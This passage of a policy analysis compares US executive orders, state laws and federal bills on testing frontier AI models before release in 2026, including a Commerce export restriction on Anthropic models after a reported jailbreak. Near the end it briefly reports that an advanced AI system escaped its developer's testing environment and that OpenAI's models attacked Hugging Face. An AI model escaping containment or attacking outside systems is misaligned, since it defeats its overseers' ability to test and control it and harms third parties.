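The December order counts against this explanation. Of all that year's orders, it most directly carried out the promise not to regulate, yet it was still delayed 20 days. The promise also can't by itself explain why Trump refused to sign on 21 May but agreed on 2 June, since it was the same on both dates. Commerce's export letter also restricted a private product far more severely than the draft he rejected would have.

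Analysts disagree about whether the June order broke with the earlier promise. CSIS thought the administration still had little desire to regulate and doubted that the order would change how developers worked with the government. The law firm McDermott saw a new security agenda and more government involvement, alongside the old rhetoric (*New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). A&O Shearman thought the order seemed intended to achieve something similar to government approval through voluntary participation.

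CSIS is right about the text, since the order requires nothing of developers and the largest ones already shared their models. A&O Shearman's reading became more plausible ten days later, when Anthropic lost two products and a voluntary review began to look like the safer choice. But that reading concerns what officials intended, which can't be determined from the order alone.

Only the unnamed former official directly links the early rhetoric to the difficulty of drafting the order. Trump's public record supports the general idea but cannot show how much this mattered to him in May.

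### Doubt about whether testing is worth the cost

Some people had sensible reasons to want a weaker order. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised a Democratic-led Senate committee, told the Associated Press that testing the strongest models before release was a "reasonable idea" but could greatly harm innovation. According to Frazier, Sacks told Trump that the leading laboratories were already working with the government before releasing models. If so, a longer wait might have improved security only slightly.

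This explanation best fits the edits made between May and June. The White House cut the window from 90 days to 30 and left the benchmark, the framework and the lead agencies almost unchanged. If Trump had objected to government testing altogether, he could have deleted that section and signed the rest of the order.

This explanation accounts less well for the timing. Sacks had already asked for a shorter window that week, and officials could have shortened it before inviting anyone to the Oval Office. The White House also published no estimate of what a 90-day window would cost developers or what agencies would learn from it. It then stopped CAISI from publishing reports that might have helped outsiders judge whether the tests were useful.

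British experience offers some evidence that testing can be worthwhile. Transformer reports that the safety information OpenAI published on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published on Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding by Transformer's figures, or about eight times by the Associated Press's.

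Developers choose what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately, so the comparison doesn't prove that the British tests were better. Still, weak results from a small, poorly funded center would be as much a reason to improve the testing as to shorten it.

The doubts are well documented because people expressed them under their own names. That they changed the order is an inference from the edits, supported by unnamed sources who said Sacks had asked for the 30-day limit.

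### Why the export restriction was quick

Commerce's letter to Anthropic is the clearest evidence that the administration could act when it wanted to. On 12 June, agencies were still protective of their authority, legal powers were still in doubt, and the promise not to regulate still stood, but Commerce acted within three days of the models' release.

One reason is that the letter needed fewer people to agree than an order does. It also concerned one company and a specific report of a jailbreak. An order that applies to every frontier developer raises harder questions, such as which models to cover and how long tests should take, and gives every developer a reason to lobby. Anthropic was also already feuding with the Pentagon, so it may have had fewer defenders in the administration.

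Transformer, however, describes the decision as the result of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less important. On this account, private access and rivalry could lead to a quick restriction as well as a delay. Commerce denies that it acted on a phone call, but this is hard to check because the evidence is unpublished.

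Officials moved quickly partly because they gave little weight to technical advice. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but Transformer found little sign that CAISI's tests affected the decision. A quick restriction would have been easier to defend if officials had shown why the jailbreak was too dangerous to leave in place for a few more days.

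The other fast measures also needed agreement from relatively few people. Trump could revoke the reporting duty Biden had imposed with one signature, and the chief executive of one of the companies that signed the accord had reportedly drafted its text. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, but the number of people who could object seems to predict speed better than the subject or the danger does.

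## Executive action and statute compared

A president can issue an executive order without approval from anyone outside his administration, while a federal statute usually needs 60 votes in the Senate just to end debate. Congress worked on frontier AI bills for much of 2026 but had passed none by early December. California, New York and Illinois did enact laws on frontier models, which impose duties on developers that Trump's June order does not.

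### Seven tests

| Test | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks if the White House agrees | Usually months or years |
| Power to bind companies | Only through existing law | Can create new duties, within the Constitution |
| Penalties | Only those in existing law | Can create fines, crimes and a right to sue |
| Money and staff | Redirects what Congress has already provided | Can create offices and fund them |
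| Durability | Lasts until a president revokes it | Lasts until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires |
| Court review | Outsiders can rarely enforce it, but can challenge what agencies do under it | Can open or restrict access to the courts |
| Ease of correction | The president can amend it in a day | Congress must act again, unless it let an agency set the details |

The table describes the usual case, but a statute can be weak on several of these tests if Congress writes it badly or the president opposes it.

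A statute is harder to remove than an executive order, but a president can decline to enforce it. Biden's 2023 AI order lasted less than 15 months because Trump could revoke it without anyone's agreement. In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it for about a year while he arranged a sale.

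Congress can guard against a president's refusal to enforce a law by letting others enforce it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier developers, would let state attorneys general sue over most violations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). A state such as California could then sue over those violations even if a president who disliked the law kept the Justice Department from doing so.

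Statutes don't always give companies better access to the courts. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most Commerce Department decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it can't make the easier argument that the department acted arbitrarily. Congress therefore helped make Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic hard to challenge.

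A law that creates an office often leaves its budget to a separate spending bill, so a new AI regulator could legally exist but have no staff to run its tests. Funding is even harder to secure through an executive order. The June order could only direct the budget office to look for existing grant programs with money available.

### Youngstown and the president's power

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman expected a steelworkers' strike and ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts have since relied mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which compares what the president does with what Congress has said:

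- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has said nothing, the president has only his own constitutional powers, and the answer is uncertain. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight".
- If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution gives the matter to him alone.

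Truman lost partly because Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize factories in labor disputes in 1947 and had decided against it.

The June order raises few problems of this kind, since the president can direct his own agencies and invite companies to cooperate. But an order that made developers hand over their models without relying on a statute would fall into Jackson's zone of twilight at best, and a president has little constitutional power of his own over what a private company sells at home. He could cite national security, but Truman did the same in wartime and the Supreme Court still ruled against him.

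Congress could also limit the executive's power. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would make that procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. A president who used another method for the same purpose would violate the statute. Lutnick might still have been able to send his letter under the act, because he gave a different reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models.

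### Old statutes and new subjects

Presidents usually avoid the steel-mill problem by finding an old statute whose words seem to cover what they want. The Supreme Court has become less willing to accept this. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president "regulate" importation during a declared emergency, and Trump relied on it to impose tariffs after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February, the Court held six to three that the Act does not authorize tariffs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026).

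The six justices in the majority had different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive decisions of great economic or political importance. The administration had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency powers or foreign affairs. Roberts answered, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (Reason, 2026). He also suggested that courts should be skeptical when a president uses a claimed emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the text's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case.

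Only three justices endorsed the broader principle in this case, so the Court has not forbidden new uses of old emergency laws. A lawyer defending an AI order would still have a harder job than before. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges have also decided for themselves what an unclear statute means, instead of deferring to any reasonable reading by the agency.

The Defense Production Act shows where the limits of executive power might fall. It gives the president some power to collect information about industries that matter to national defense, so a duty to report training runs and test results is fairly close to its text. The Act also lets the president prioritize defense orders and allocate materials, but a ban on releasing a model until the NSA has finished testing it would do neither, so it is much further from the text.

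The legal basis for Commerce's use of export law against Anthropic is mixed. Congress clearly gave the department power over exports of sensitive technology, whereas a president has a weaker claim to impose tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports. But Commerce would still have to persuade a judge that a foreigner typing a question into Claude receives an export.

Courts are also slow to limit executive action. Trump imposed the first of the tariffs in February 2025 and collected them for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled against him. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that a lower court had already ruled against both sets of tariffs. Winning in court may not help an AI company much if it has already lost access to its customers for a year.

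### A developer refuses the 30 days

Suppose a developer plans to give a powerful new model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public a month later. Officials ask for access from 30 January, the earliest date in the June order's 30-day window, and the developer refuses.

Under the order, the refusal has no direct legal consequence. The developer pays no fine and can release the model on 1 March as planned. It doesn't have to explain its refusal or ask whether the model passes the NSA's threshold. Officials can't get a court order, because the developer has broken no duty. Unless one of the banks helps them, they may have to wait until the public release in April to test the model.

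Agencies could also respond to a refusal by buying a competitor's model, and Commerce could look for grounds to require an export license, since section 5(a) of the order, as published by the White House, leaves agencies' existing powers intact. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) calls the framework "voluntary, but operationally consequential" and advises companies to record how they test models and decide to release them. A company that planned to refuse would especially need those records, but it couldn't know in advance whether it would face no consequences or lose its foreign customers.

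Suppose Congress had passed a law requiring 30 days of government access to any covered model, with a fine of up to $1 million for each day of refusal. The FRONTIER Act uses that daily rate for other violations. Commerce would send the developer a notice, and the developer could give access or contest the notice before a judge, for instance by arguing that its model was below the threshold. If the developer refused access for all 30 days and then lost, it would owe up to $30 million.

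A $30 million fine may not deter a large company. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue, or about $13.7 million a day, so the fine would equal at most a little over two days' revenue for them. A company in a close race might pay it to release a model a month before its rival. To prevent that, Congress would probably need to forbid release until officials had received access, or let a court order the developer to comply.

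A fine still has some advantages over the order. The developer knows the cost of refusing before it decides, and every developer faces the same rule. Other companies would also learn from a court ruling how far the law reaches, but they learn very little from a private argument with the White House.

No federal law requires government testing of frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act would not change that. It would require the largest developers to hire a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator could see unredacted records "at any time", and a developer that denied it access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

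The secretary could then issue an emergency order against the model. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, nearly three-quarters of the daily revenue of a company at the $5 billion threshold. Willful violations would also be crimes.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) show what legislatures have actually managed to agree on.

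| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 training operations; main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Similar |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report with each new frontier model | Similar |
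| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Who gets the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to send summaries to the state describing the risks from models they use only internally. This could matter for an unreleased model, which the June order covers only if its developer volunteers it.

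Illinois's SB 315 adds outside safety audits, which California and New York do not require and the White House accord only asks for.

Developers can say no under the June order, while the California and New York laws require them to have a plan and follow it. However, these laws largely let developers decide how much risk to accept in that plan. They do not require developers to let government testers examine a model before release, and they give no official the power to stop a launch. The fines are also small for companies of this size.

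Even so, they replace some of what the federal government lost when Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement. Because the safety plans are public, they also help people without access to classified benchmarks or the White House's unpublished framework.

### Legislatures delay and narrow things too

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 but did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut a model down and yearly outside audits, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought fines tied to the cost of training. Before passing the bill, lawmakers dropped a proposed new regulator and weakened the power to sue over harm that had not yet occurred.

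Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold he had criticized but dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases and the compulsory audits. He probably cared more about how much the law required than about whom it covered.

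New York narrowed its law after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and would have taken effect 90 days after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. She agreed to sign only after lawmakers promised amendments, which they passed in early 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and moved the effective date to January 2027. The cut in fines was proportionally larger than the June order's reduction from 90 days to 30.

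Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination never took effect in its original form. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

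The White House helped stop Utah's HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House sent the state senate's majority leader a letter on 12 February calling it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator from his own party with 69.5% of the vote. The letter had no legal force, but it may have done more against a state AI law than the December order did in its first months.

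The European Union has had the same difficulty. Its AI Act of 2024 set strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies complained about the burden, and the technical standards meant to explain the duties were late. An amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It moved the main date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not postpone the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

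Both executive action and legislation have been weakened, and industry objections played a part in most of these cases. The public can see much more of how this happens when a legislature is involved. Anyone can compare the two versions of the RAISE Act or read Newsom's veto message, but the May draft of Trump's order became public only because somebody leaked it.

### The federal bills

The table gives the position of the main federal proposals in early December 2026, apart from the failed moratorium on state laws of 2025.

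| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Make developers submit advanced models to Energy Department tests before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Introduced; not passed |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require reports and outside audits; freeze certain state AI laws for three years | Discussion draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
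| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require safety plans, audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders; preempt state laws on the same subjects | In two House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Senate talks (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) | Create a duty to prevent catastrophic risks; let the government block some models; preempt state AI laws | No published text |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 (Sanders, Casar) | Ban the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced; not passed |

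Other proposals include Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, which would have NIST lead a process for testing models, and Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes these and several more.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order. They invited comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft also dealt with AI's effect on workers (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

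The draft Great American AI Act met opposition almost immediately. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that House Democrats' AI commission rejected it as inadequate. Some in the industry also opposed it, and many observers thought it would not get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to its three-year freeze on state laws. Fiefia, who signed their letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

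The sponsors responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space, and Technology committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. By November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties but was still in committee.

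The Senate did not get as far as a bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a plan with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Stan (2026), citing Reuters' unnamed sources, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the plan would have let a company go to federal court if the government blocked its model. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

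Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go and who should run the tests. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz told them he was "frustrated by that."

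### Why none has passed

Preemption is probably the hardest problem. Technology companies want one national rule. In Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an economist at the trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, so it is not much of a guide. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument by pointing to state online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can keep to do so.

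The original FRONTIER Act tried to compromise by preempting only new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. But the preempted duties were the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and Trahan's office named all three laws as targets of the preemption clause.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. That satisfies many defenders of state laws but gives up most of what the industry wanted. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are stricter. A state that required faster incident reports but no audits, for instance, would be stricter than the federal law on one point and looser on another.

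*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

Congress had other reasons to wait. Republican leaders focused on innovation, elections were coming in November, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Democrats won both chambers and will take over in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that they had no consensus on what to include in a final bill. They also had not agreed on preemption or on whether to create a Senate committee for AI. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who wants such a committee,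 acknowledged that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Even if all of them voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A frontier AI law in the next two years therefore probably needs either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

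Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats could align their proposals with the White House's March framework. Doing so might win Trump's signature, but the framework's main aims include protecting children and keeping electricity prices down. A bill built around them could pass without any serious requirement to test frontier models.

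### Acting first or waiting for Congress

The best argument for acting by order first is that some of the work is urgent and needs no new law. CISA could tell federal agencies to patch dangerous flaws within three days because Congress had already given it that power. Officials can also use an order to try out a procedure. After a year of voluntary tests, they would know much better how long a review takes and which tests are worth making compulsory.

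This second advantage depends on officials sharing what they learn. Congress will gain little from the trial if the framework stays unpublished and CAISI stays silent. An order could also make legislators feel that someone has dealt with the problem, though there is little sign of this so far. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft two days after the June order, and the members of Congress who introduced bills over the summer plainly did not think the order was enough.

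The case for waiting for Congress rests on consent as well as legal power. It holds that a rule that can keep a product off the market should be made by people voters can remove, after a public debate, and be open to appeal in court. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that Congress should also match the strongest protections that states have established. But waiting has no fixed end. If the government had waited for Congress to act before testing models for hacking, it would have run no such tests in 2026.

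The argument for waiting is much stronger for compulsory measures than for voluntary ones. A mistaken voluntary measure does limited harm, and the president can withdraw it. A compulsory measure can take a product away from all its users, as happened after Lutnick's letter.

### Duties from Congress, thresholds from agencies

Congress could decide who has which obligations, set the fines and provide for appeals, then let an agency choose the thresholds and update the tests. American environmental and drug laws work roughly like this. This division of work would address the main practical objection to an AI statute, that the technology will have changed before Congress can amend it.

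The Constitution allows Congress to let an agency decide which AI models a law covers, if Congress gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Some judges want a stricter test, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a broad delegation over telephone subsidies by six votes to three. A law that requires an agency to cover models that could materially help someone carry out a major cyberattack would probably be specific enough.

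The FRONTIER Act follows this design in part. It sets an initial threshold of 10^26 training operations and creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum contents of a safety plan. Even if the bill had become law the day it was introduced, those rules would not have been due until January 2027, and Congress would still have needed voluntary measures in the meantime.

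The bill, however, would let the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator could not cover those models unless Congress changed the law. A threshold based on what a model can do, like the NSA's classified benchmark, would adapt better, though a company would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to it.

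The emergency powers are more carefully designed. A first order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. The secretary would also have to say what the developer must do to get the order lifted.

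If that law had been in force in June 2026, Lutnick would have had trouble using its emergency power against Fable 5. He would have needed to show an imminent risk that the model would materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak fell far short of that threshold. If officials had stronger evidence, they would have had to put it in a written finding and defend it at a hearing.
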